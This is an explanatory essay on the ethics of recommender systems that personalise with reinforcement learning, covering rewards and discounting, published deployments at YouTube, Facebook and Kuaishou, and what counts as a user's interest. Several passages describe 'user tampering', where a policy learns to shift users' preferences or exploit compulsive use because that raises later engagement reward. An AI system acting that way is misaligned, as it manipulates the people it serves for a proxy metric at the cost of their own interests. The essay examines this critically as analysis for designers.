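# Ethical design of information systems that personalise with reinforcement learning

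## How reinforcement learning personalises

Personalisation is the automatic selection of what each user of an information system sees or receives, using data about that user. Music apps select songs this way, social networks select posts and notifications, and health apps select reminders. *Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene, Shmueli and Ray, 2023) traces how the methods changed. The earliest systems relied on experts' rules, and later ones asked users for ratings. Platforms then began to record what people did (clicks, scrolling, time spent on a page) without asking them anything. The newest systems use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They show a user something, record the reaction and adjust.

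Reinforcement learning became known through games and robotics, where a program can practise against itself or in a simulator. Recommender systems cannot practise this way. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which describes a system they built for YouTube, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) point out that nobody can observe the reward for a recommendation without making it to a real user.

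### State, action, reward, policy

In a music app that plays one song after another, the state is what the app knows about the listener at a given moment, chiefly the history of songs played, skipped and liked. The action is the song it offers next. After the listener reacts, the system receives a number called the reward, and the reaction joins the history, which gives the next state. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the system knows about a user to what it shows or sends next. The policy usually gives every song in the catalogue a probability, and the app then draws a song at random according to those probabilities or chooses one in a further step.

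*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms for a large public set of music-listening records. The reward is one point for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the listener heard. A track heard to the end scores 0.1, or 1.1 if the listener also likes it, so one like counts as much as ten complete plays. The researchers chose that ratio, and other weights could favour other music. A reward of this sort is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what matters, which here is perhaps whether the listener is glad to have spent the hour listening. Commercial systems mostly reward engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, shares and return visits.

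Training pushes the policy towards the highest expected value of a discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action and r₁ the reward for the next one. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. At 0, only the next reaction matters. Matveev and colleagues use 0.9, which makes a like ten songs from now worth about 35% of a like now. Their sum also stops at the end of a listening session, so the "long-term user satisfaction" they aim for covers only the songs in that session.

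The expected sum of rewards is an average over the histories that the system's own policy would bring about. A policy can therefore raise the sum either by choosing well for the listener as they are now or by leading them into states where rewards come more easily. The discount factor determines how much the second way can add to the sum. Designers may use it for a technical reason rather than as a judgement about how much a person's future matters. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply it to reduce statistical noise in training.

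### Two songs and three kinds of system

Many personalised systems do not use full reinforcement learning. A click predictor estimates the probability that the user will click on or play each item, and a fixed rule (usually "highest first") turns the estimates into a choice. A bandit learns from the results of its own choices. It picks the action with the best immediate reward and ignores how that action affects the user's later state. It also explores occasionally, choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn its effect. Full reinforcement learning also explores, but it takes later rewards into account. Matveev and colleagues describe the bandit as the special case of reinforcement learning in which every history is one step long.

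For example, suppose a play earns a reward of 1, a skip earns 0, and only the next two songs count. If the app offers song A, the listener plays it with probability 0.6. Song A leaves the listener's tastes unchanged, so the probability of playing the next song is also 0.6. Song B comes from a new genre. The listener plays it with probability 0.5, but it raises the probability of playing the next song to 0.9.

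The click predictor and the bandit both pick A, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two sums are:

Song A: 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14

Song B: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31

Full reinforcement learning therefore picks song B. Song B lowers the probability of a play by 0.1 now but raises it by 0.3 later, so it is the better choice whenever 0.3γ > 0.1, which means any discount factor γ above one third. If the new taste were permanent and every later play had probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, γ would only need to exceed one quarter. A bandit might try song B while exploring, but it would record a play rate of 0.5 and return to song A. If it later recommended songs to the same listener, it could use the new taste but would not credit song B for it.

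The numbers are 0.5 and 0.9 whether song B educates the listener or exploits them. The song may have opened up a kind of music that the listener will be grateful for in ten years, or it may belong to a genre that people play compulsively and wish they didn't. Each case is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants, whatever its cause. Telling them apart requires information that the reward leaves out, such as reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a choice or influence after informed thought about it. Researchers call it user tampering when a policy learns to change opinions or preferences because the change brings more reward later.

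Full reinforcement learning is not always necessary. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), plain prediction followed by a fixed rule is enough if the system's actions do not influence the data it will meet later. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's software platform for reinforcement learning, which includes a tool that tests for much the same condition before training begins. The tool fits a model of how states follow from actions, then looks for a feature of the state that both changes with the system's actions and helps to predict rewards. If it finds none, the problem reduces to a bandit problem.

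The two-song listener would pass this test because of the listener's taste. So an engineer who uses the test to find out whether reinforcement learning has anything to offer also finds out whether the system can change the user's situation in a way that increases its reward. For notifications, the relevant feature could be as innocent as the number of messages a person has already received that day.

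### Live users and stored records

A system can learn from live users by acting under its current policy and updating that policy from their reactions. It can also learn from stored records of what earlier policies did. Large platforms mix the two. The learner that Chen and colleagues built for YouTube had no real-time control of the site. It trained on batches of data collected at intervals of several hours, much of it generated by other recommenders with quite different policies.

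Stored records contain reactions only to what the old policy chose to show. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten imaginary items, numbered 1 to 10, each earning a reward equal to its number. The old policy favours the worst items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A learner that ignores this history chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item then gets less than 5% of the choices, the same share as the worst, and items 5 and 6 are chosen most often. To correct this, each record is weighted by the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's probability of making it. Records of rarely shown items then count for more, and the learner settles on item 10. The missing reactions also make it hard to estimate from old records how a new policy would perform.

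Exploration fills gaps in the data by collecting new feedback, but it gives some users a choice that the system rates as worse. Chen and colleagues rule out purely random exploration on YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. They instead sample from videos that the policy already rates highly.

### Three systems in use

The YouTube system of 2018 is no longer current, but few deployments have been publicly documented in such detail. Its state was a neural network's summary of the videos a person had seen and how they had reacted. Its actions were videos from a catalogue of millions. A recommended video that the user did not click on received a reward of zero, and the system added up rewards over the following four to ten hours. It was one of many programs that proposed candidate videos, which a separate model ranked before anyone saw them.

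Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the system one after another on live traffic. Training on data from exploration raised viewing time by 0.07%. Weighting the records as described above made no significant difference to viewing time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, which the researchers read as a sign of more enjoyment. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing a whole page of videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. By the researchers' reasoning in the second test, that drop would suggest slightly less enjoyment. The 0.85% is also a gain over the previous version of the same reinforcement learner, so it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a recommender without it. The three gains can't be added together either, because each experiment started from a system that the previous one had changed.

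Facebook's notification system comes closer to a direct test of reinforcement learning, because there it replaced click prediction. The old system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification or go on to a "meaningful interaction", then combined these predictions into a score for filtering candidates. Gauci and colleagues wanted to account for effects that appear long after the decision or that nobody can trace to a single notification. In their version, the state describes the person and the candidate notification, and the two actions are send and drop. The reward increases with interactions and activity on Facebook, and a penalty is subtracted for each notification sent.

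For each candidate notification, the system estimates the discounted sum it can expect if it sends the notification and if it drops it. These estimates correspond to 1.31 and 1.14 in the two-song example. The system sends the notification if the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a threshold. A controller adjusts this threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to that of the old system, which suggests that any improvement came from choosing better moments and messages, not simply from sending more.

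The engineers retrained the policy daily, with some exploration. It performed about as well as the old system at first, then better as it learned from data it had generated itself. The engineers report "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" for certain types of notification but give no figure. The penalty, meant to control volume, is the only part of the reward that could represent the burden of interrupting someone.

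A more recent case comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) apply reinforcement learning to the relationship between a viewer and a creator, which they expect to progress from clicking to following to sending paid gifts. The state includes how long the viewer has watched the creator and how many gifts the viewer has sent them. The action is a weight that moves the creator up or down in the viewer's ranking. The system receives rewards for clicks, proper views, follows and gifts.

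In a live test on the Kwai live-stream feed from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million people in the treatment group, revenue was 38.64% higher than with an ordinary ranking model. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 60%. The number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts make up most of the revenue, the average giver spent nearly a third more, which raises the question of who those givers were. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the system was optimised for watch time, watch time rose by only 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, though Li and colleagues consider these gains highly significant for a platform of that size.

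Kuaishou's researchers say that their model achieves higher "user satisfaction", which they measure by session length, watch time and click rate. All three companies' papers report engagement or money as outcomes, so they are good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve the measures it is rewarded for, but weak evidence about whether users were better off.

### What platforms disclose

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from documents like these, which companies voluntarily publish for other engineers. Facebook announced the release of its Horizon software in a post on its engineering site, where it said it used the method for notifications, suggestions from its assistant M and streaming video quality. That is more than many companies disclose, but it omits what an outsider would need to judge the system. Gauci and colleagues list the ingredients of the notification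 reward without their weights. Chen and colleagues say only that YouTube's reward reflects "different user activities". Outsiders also can't tell from a 2018 paper what either company runs in December 2026.

Companies disclose little about how their systems use reinforcement learning, which leads to mistakes. Greene and colleagues use Facebook's News Feed as an example and cite the Horizon paper for it, but the deployments described in that paper are for notifications and video streaming. The term "reinforcement learning" can also mislead. According to Matveev and colleagues, deployed recommenders such as OneRec use it to align their choices with an existing ranking model, not to optimise long-term reward. In the standard method for training chat assistants, as Greene and colleagues describe it, people rank sample answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions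 serve as the reward for training the assistant. This is reinforcement learning, but the rankings come from hired annotators, and nothing in the method adapts the assistant to the person using it.

Knowing that a company "uses reinforcement learning" is of little use without knowing which reward the system uses, how far ahead it adds up rewards, and whether it learns from the effects of its own actions on users. Writing before the European Union finished its AI Act, Greene and colleagues thought that platforms might not even have a duty to tell users that they use the method.

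### Five features, and where they come from

Greene and colleagues argue that five features set this kind of personalisation ethically apart from what came before:

- unprecedented interactivity, speed and automatic adaptation
- excessive volumes of behavioural training data
- collection and processing of data that nobody can specify in advance
- modification of human behaviour without consent
- "pathological" behaviour by systems that optimise business metrics

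They see these features as a threat to personal autonomy and, at the scale of a large platform, to political stability. They base this on how the algorithms work and on findings from psychology and other fields. Their argument includes no measurement of how a reinforcement learner affected a platform's users. Several of the features are also older than the method.

Business metrics such as clicks are only proxies for a system's goal. Even without reinforcement learning, a system that predicts clicks can favour headlines that attract readers and then disappoint them. Reinforcement learning searches more widely and can find whole sequences of actions that raise the metric, including sequences that do so by changing the user.

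Other personalisation methods also need a lot of data, though Greene and colleagues give reasons to expect reinforcement learning to need more. Feedback is sparse, successive observations of one person contain overlapping information, and old records stay useful for training new policies, which gives platforms a motive to stockpile them. But when Matveev and colleagues gave their reinforcement learner and two ordinary predictors the same data, training time and computing power, the reinforcement learner still scored higher on estimated session reward. The test used stored records and no live users, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must always need more data. It does need a different kind of record, which preserves the order of events and, ideally, the probability of each choice the old system made.

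Speed seems to deserve less weight than it gets. Facebook retrained its notification policy once a day and YouTube's data arrived with a lag of up to 24 hours, a pace that a click predictor can match. Greene and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study in which personalised TikTok videos activated one brain network more strongly than non-personalised ones did, but that comparison concerns personalisation by any algorithm. Interactivity is specific to reinforcement learning only in the narrow sense that the system chooses each action partly for the reactions it will make possible later.

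Exploration is the main reason nobody can specify in advance what data a system will collect. Bandits and full reinforcement learning both explore, but a predictor that always shows its top-scoring item does not. When a system picks some actions at random, its operator cannot say beforehand what a given person will receive or what the system will learn from it. With millions of users, some will get a long run of poor choices by chance. The related complaint that companies reuse stored data for purposes nobody foresaw applies to machine learning in general.

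Behaviour modification is the hardest item on the list to assign. Greene and colleagues compare it to operant conditioning, in which an animal or person acquires a behaviour because of its consequences, and they object that nobody can consent to a habit while unaware that it is forming. Advertisers and ordinary recommenders form habits too. A click predictor that plays song A all day may well narrow a listener's taste, but in the simple case its training gives it no credit for doing so. Full reinforcement learning does give credit, because the later plays count towards the sum, and training then favours whatever produced them. Of everything on the list, this most clearly separates full reinforcement learning from both the click predictor and the bandit. It also allows a system to introduce someone to a genre they come to love.

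Greene and colleagues propose three directions for research. The first is to build simulators with artificial users, in which researchers can swap one reward for another and watch for addictive patterns without exposing real people to them. But a simulator contains only the reactions its builders put into it, and one fitted to engagement records would reproduce song B's 0.5 and 0.9 without showing whether the listener approved. The second is to build sandboxes, controlled environments where a limited number of consenting people use the real system, and to pool the results of several small experiments to detect subtle harms. The third is to draw on ethics, law and critical social theory to ask how such systems could support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Here they raise the possibility that users might help decide what the reward should be, but leave the question open.

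## What counts as a user's interest

A designer who wants the reward to serve users must first decide what serving them means. "What users want" could refer to what they do, what they say they want, what they would endorse on reflection, or what makes their lives go better. These often agree, but a system trained on one of them will still act on it when they differ.

### Four notions, three people

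Economists speak of revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. Reflective endorsement differs from both because it is hypothetical. It is what a person would approve of after careful thought, which they may never have given the matter. Well-being is what is good for a person, whatever they think about it. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists of pleasure, satisfied desires, or things like health, knowledge and friendship.

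In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) use a similar division by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes between what someone would desire if rational and informed, what is best for them, and what is morally right. They treat stated preferences as a proxy for what people would choose after careful consideration, but someone can answer a survey question with as little thought as they give to a click.

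Consider someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it, a fan of videos that other people call worthless, and a learner who dislikes practice that works. A system guided by each notion would treat them roughly as follows:

| Guide | Midnight scroller | Fan of "worthless" videos | Reluctant learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they do | Show more | Show more | Drop the practice |
| What they say they want | Depends on the hour | Show more, unless embarrassed | Probably less practice |
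| What they would endorse | Stop at a sensible time | Probably show more | Keep practising |
| What makes life go better | Let them sleep | Disputed | Keep practising |

Behaviour is a decent guide to the fan's interests but a poor guide to the scroller's and the learner's. Stated preferences are unstable, since the scroller may ask for one more video at half past midnight and then ask for a curfew the next morning. Well-being is hard to judge for the fan, because the answer depends on whose theory of a good life the designer adopts. Reflective endorsement gives a plausible answer in all three cases, but it is the hardest to observe. It also depends on facts about the person, since a learner who never wanted the skill might, after careful thought, endorse giving up.

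### From behaviour to interest

The usual defence of engagement as a measure of benefit assumes that people choose what they prefer and that what they prefer is good for them. If so, a system that gets people to choose more of its content does them good. The argument has some merit, because people know a lot about their own tastes and watching a video takes more time than praising it. Economists often trust choices over surveys for such reasons. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour, and that respondents may be reacting to the survey itself.

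People also choose things they don't want, which is a problem for the first premise. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

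Some engagement expresses opposition. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts they reacted to. The posts people liked or reposted matched their own values fairly well. The posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The comparison is based on 961 reactions from 149 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

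Engagement totals also represent only the people who react. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, a paper in the journal *Psychological Science*, reports that among 6,135 tweets by US senators, those dismissing opponents received more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. But American adults, if anything, preferred the constructive tweets.

People seem to be poor judges of what a better feed is worth to them. This would weaken a defence of the first premise that relies on larger choices than clicks, such as leaving a service or picking a different feed. In an experiment reported in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), participants first revealed their preferences and later faced a costly choice between two personalised algorithms. They were willing to pay for better recommendations, but each extra dollar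 of estimated gain raised what they would pay by only 15 cents on average. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may stay with a feed that serves them badly even by their own standards.

One objection to the second premise is that people can prefer things that are bad for them, because they lack information or have adapted their preferences to poor circumstances. Greene and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of utilitarianism, that people may cheerfully endure conditions they should not have to. Satisfying an adapted preference would count as success even while the injustice continued. A further worry is that a system could meet the standard by changing users' preferences.

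The objections to the first premise imply that behaviour needs interpreting, but it remains useful evidence. The objection to the second premise would still apply if a system could read everyone's preferences perfectly.

### One feed, two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues model the potato-chip problem mathematically. A user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and both see the same stream of posts or videos. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay.

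The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item for as long as its interest lasts. After each item there is a probability q that it is still interested. It also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session then has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. In the second it has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the phases gives:

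Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, makes sessions longer and less valuable. Suppose that v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |

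The deliberate self can foresee all this when it decides whether to open the app. If p rises above five sixths, the expected value of a visit becomes negative and the user quits. If a platform gradually increased p, engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero. Engagement is highest when the user gains nothing from visiting, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only moreishness varies.

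More use can also mean more value. If p stays at 0 and the content holds the deliberate self's interest for longer, so that an average session again lasts 15 items, the net value rises to 7.5. The platform cannot tell from session length alone whether its users are getting a net value of 7.5 or 0, because the average session lasts 15 items in both cases.

Real content probably mixes the two effects, because what is hard to put down is often enjoyable as well. In another example from the paper, the value of each item, v, rises with its moreishness, p. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, net value peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. Engagement continues to rise until p is about 0.9, where sessions last nearly 19 items and net value is again zero. Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, since net value is only 5 when p is 0.

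The platform in this model is benevolent and aims to maximise the user's value, but it fails because it observes only behaviour. Rewarding return visits would help only a little, because the deliberate self comes back whenever it expects any gain. A return visit therefore doesn't show whether the last session was worth 5 or 1.

The model is a demonstration that does not use an estimate of p from any real platform. Its stream of content does not adapt during a session, whereas a reinforcement learner's would. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's "actual" ones. If the impulsive self's enjoyment counted too, the loss of value would be smaller.

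### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. Some took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the two sets mixed together in random order. In one question, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they used Twitter, answering yes, indifferent or no.

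At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. This made it closer to a click predictor than to full reinforcement learning. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological one.

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts they follow, by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give the raw averages in a preprint of the same study, counting yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1. The averages were 0.526 for the algorithm and 0.507 for the chronological feed across all tweets, and 0.465 and 0.519 for political tweets. People therefore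 wanted most of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, but somewhat less than they wanted those in the chronological feed.

The content differed more than the ratings did. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in an early version published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 62% of the political tweets the algorithm selected expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's selection and 38% of the chronological feed. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm selected, by 0.17 standard deviations. They reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

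Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. People may well say they want to see such hostility and still not endorse that preference on reflection. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise.

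So users' stated preferences can differ from what they engage with, at least for political content on one platform. The audit did not measure well-being or reflective endorsement, since people do not reflect much when answering a half-hour paid survey about twenty tweets. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The chronological feed was not a neutral standard, because Twitter's earlier recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

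More recent work finds a larger gap when researchers ask users about their values instead of individual posts. Epstein and colleagues studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values in posts, such as tradition, caring and security, and compared them with each user's ranking of those values. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

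Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to and the algorithm shows them more such posts, though they have not tested this causally. People may also hold a value without wanting to read about it. For example, someone who cares about protecting nature may open X for football. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gets closer to what people want to see by letting them set up feeds based on their own values. The order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with the order in their engagement feeds.

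### Desires about desires

If people's choices and statements can both mislead, designers need a reason to give some of a person's desires more weight than others. Greene and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for theirs. Wanting another video is a first-order desire, while wanting not to be moved by that desire is a higher-order one, because it concerns the person's own wants. In a 1971 essay, Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug while wishing that his craving did not move him, and another who is content with his craving. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he identifies with. The midnight scroller and the fan could likewise have identical viewing records.

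Greene and colleagues take from Immanuel Kant the idea that persons can govern themselves by principles instead of being steered by impulse or by other people. This gives others a duty to respect a person's freedom to choose their own preferences. It also requires them not to go around the person's judgement, a condition that Frankfurt's test lacks. Suppose an app gets the learner to practise by secretly playing on their anxieties, and the learner later values the skill and endorses having practised. On the Kantian view, the app has still wronged them by going around their judgement. The idea applies only loosely to feeds, because Kant's autonomy means binding oneself to moral laws valid for every rational being, which has little to do with preferences about videos.

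Greene and colleagues also argue that clicks, scrolls and viewing times mostly record "subpersonal" behaviour, which is more like an involuntary blink than a deliberate wink. That seems right for much late-night scrolling. But evidence from X suggests that conscious effort is the wrong test of which behaviour reflects a user's interests. Writing a reply takes more thought than pressing a like button, yet replies were a worse guide to people's values than likes were.

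Higher-order desires can also mislead. The fan may wish they preferred serious documentaries only because their friends do. That wish would come from embarrassment, and the fan's enjoyment may be more authentic. The definition of reflective endorsement therefore requires informed thought, which excludes any wish that would disappear once the person thought about where it came from.

### The charge of paternalism

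Designers who discount users' behaviour as evidence of their interests risk becoming paternalists, who override people's choices for those people's own good. A critic can question their authority to do this, since they don't know users' lives, may mistake their own class's taste for quality, and have power over millions of people who never agreed to be improved. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who want platforms to model people better, assume which self is the real one.

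The study by Kim and colleagues shows how easily an outside standard can enter an account of users' interests. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. "Quality" meant the reliability score that NewsGuard, a rating company, gave the source. The researchers deliberately left out the four people in their survey who showed no such gap, so the study can't show how common it is. They then asked each participant to build a feed for a fictional person. Participants favoured accuracy and diversity, though they kept some entertaining material, and they judged the results more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. But they were judging their own work, and people may well choose more news and less fun for a stranger than they would want for themselves.

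The objection succeeds against a designer who removes the fan's videos because they are worthless. It is much weaker in the scroller's case. If the scroller has asked the app to stop at midnight, playing another video would override their own decision. The learner's case falls in between, because someone who signs up for a language course gives the app some authority to set dull exercises, but that authority is limited and they should be able to withdraw it.

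Designers who defer to what users do still have to judge which actions to count, how much weight to give each, and how far ahead to look. At X, for example, someone decided how much a reply should count compared with a like, and a different weight would have produced a different feed from the same behaviour.

The most defensible position is to aim for what users endorse on reflection and to treat their behaviour as evidence of it. Surveys can help to estimate what users endorse, including as a training signal, provided designers do not treat quick answers as considered ones. Designers should act on their own view of well-being only where the user has asked for that kind of help or where the harm is serious and hard to dispute. The second exception is somewhat paternalistic, but a rule with no exceptions would require an app to keep supplying whatever a person in crisis clicked on.

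### Whose interest the system serves

Commercial systems serve other parties as well as the user. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) classify the objectives that guide platforms' recommendations by comparing a benchmark of independent advice with fifteen other objectives that may lead platforms to depart from it systematically. In ordinary usage, an independent adviser recommends what suits the person asking and has no stake in the answer. For the music app, the question would be whether it would still recommend song B if nobody earned anything from the next play.

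Many of the fifteen are commercial, such as sponsored recommendations, promotion of the platform's own products and the creation of advertising space. The list also includes engagement and retention, which commercial systems usually use as the reward, so Franck and Peitz class that reward as a possible source of departures from independent advice. Preference learning is on the list as well and presumably includes exploration, which can benefit the user later but serves the system at the time.

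The list also includes public welfare and the safety of the platform, so a departure from independent advice is not automatically wrong. A platform that declines to recommend a dangerous stunt video to an enthusiast may be protecting other people against that user's wishes. The benchmark shows when a recommendation departs from the user's interest, but someone still has to judge whether the reason was good enough.

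The platform's and the advertiser's interests overlap but differ. Social media companies earn money by selling attention, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, so they gain from longer use and more exposure to advertisements. An advertiser wants a sale or a change of opinion, and gains nothing when someone who will never buy scrolls for an extra hour. The user may not want to spend more time on the platform, buy anything or be persuaded.

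Creators have their own interests. In February 2026, France's competition authority described deep imbalances between the country's more than 150,000 professional video creators and the few platforms they depend on, according to PPC Land's *France's watchdog finds YouTube and TikTok trap creators* (2026). Fairer exposure for creators could give viewers more variety or videos they would rather skip. The rise in revenue on Kuaishou's live-stream feed benefited the company and probably some creators, but not necessarily the viewers who paid for gifts.

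Economic theory gives little reason to expect the market to align these interests. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2022) models a monopolist whose buyers learn how well its product suits them only by using it. Under some conditions, the firm profits from recommending the product to people it suits badly. Banning such recommendations may raise welfare, but it may also backfire. Competition may not prevent the problem either. *Recommendation Power and Competition* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) finds conditions under which both firms in a two-firm model choose to bias their recommendations.

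An honest adviser who earns no commission works for the user, but still has to decide whether someone scrolling at midnight would benefit more from the next video or from going to bed. The benevolent platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no conflict of interest, yet it ends up offering sessions that have no value to its users. A company could remove every advertisement and make the same mistake if it still treated time spent as proof of benefit.

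## Turning interests into rewards and limits

A reinforcement learning system maximises the reward its designers specify. Designers must therefore express users' interests as rewards or as limits on how the system may pursue them. They cannot directly measure whether a user's evening was well spent, so every reward is a proxy, including one based on surveys. Designers need to know how well a proxy will track users' interests once a system starts to optimise it.

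### Why optimisation widens the gap

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of the explanation is statistical. Suppose a video's score is its true value to the viewer plus an error, and that value and error are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a system picks the higher-scoring of two videos, the winner's score is on average 0.8 above the mean, of which 0.4 is value and 0.4 is error. If it picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 videos, the winner's score is on average about 4.6 above the mean, of which 2.3 is error, so the same scoring rule selects for larger errors when there are more videos to choose from.

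The viewer in this example still gains from the larger choice, because true value rises too. The outcome is worse if whatever raises the score eventually lowers the value, as in the version of the potato-chip model where moreish content is also more enjoyable. In that version, optimising session length weakly could make users better off, but optimising it strongly would leave them with no value.

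Reinforcement learning searches more widely than click prediction, which makes it a stronger optimiser. Creators add to the optimisation pressure by making more of whatever the reward favours. If a measure tracked satisfaction last year under a different system, that is only weak evidence that it will still do so after a new system has trained on it.

### What the signals record

Platforms have a handful of signals to build a reward from, and each fails differently.

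| Signal | What it records | How it fails as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest in a title or picture | Favours promises that the item doesn't keep |
| Viewing time | Attention, or at least a running screen | Favours long items and items that are hard to stop |
| Like, share or reply | A reaction, often a public one | Favours what people want to be seen approving, or want to argue with |
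| Survey answer | A judgement at one moment | Few people answer, and most answer quickly |
| "Show me less" button | Firm rejection | Few people press it, and not pressing it isn't approval |
| Return after weeks | Expected benefit, habit or lack of an alternative | Arrives too late to show which item deserves the credit |

The signals closest to a considered judgement tend to be the rarest. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses a public set of 68 million viewing records from a video app. Viewers clicked in 37.7% of the records, liked in 1.6% and pressed a "hate" button in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. A learner that simply adds these signals together will mostly learn about clicks.

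The rarity of rejection signals is not a strong reason to leave them out. In the Kuaishou system for strengthening ties between viewers and creators, paid gifts occur in only about 0.01% of training samples. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same network on clicks and views, which are much more common and help it to learn about gifts. The company did this work for a signal that brings in money, but engineers could try the same technique on "hate" presses.

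Rewarding a system when users return after several weeks avoids some of the faults of rewarding quick reactions, because a misleading headline rarely brings anyone back a month later. But someone who returns in March may have seen thousands of items in February, and the system needs a lot of data to estimate which of them led to the return. The reward also doesn't distinguish a person who came back gladly from one who tried to quit and failed.

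### From a few answers to a reward

Surveys reach a tiny share of views, so a platform that wants to use them has to train a model to predict the missing answers. Some viewers see a question such as "Was this worth your time?" after a video. Engineers store each answer with what the system knew about the person and the video, then fit a model that predicts the probability of a yes. That model can score every item for every user, including users who have never answered a survey. The reward therefore includes a predicted answer, and even a real answer is only a proxy for what the person would endorse on reflection.

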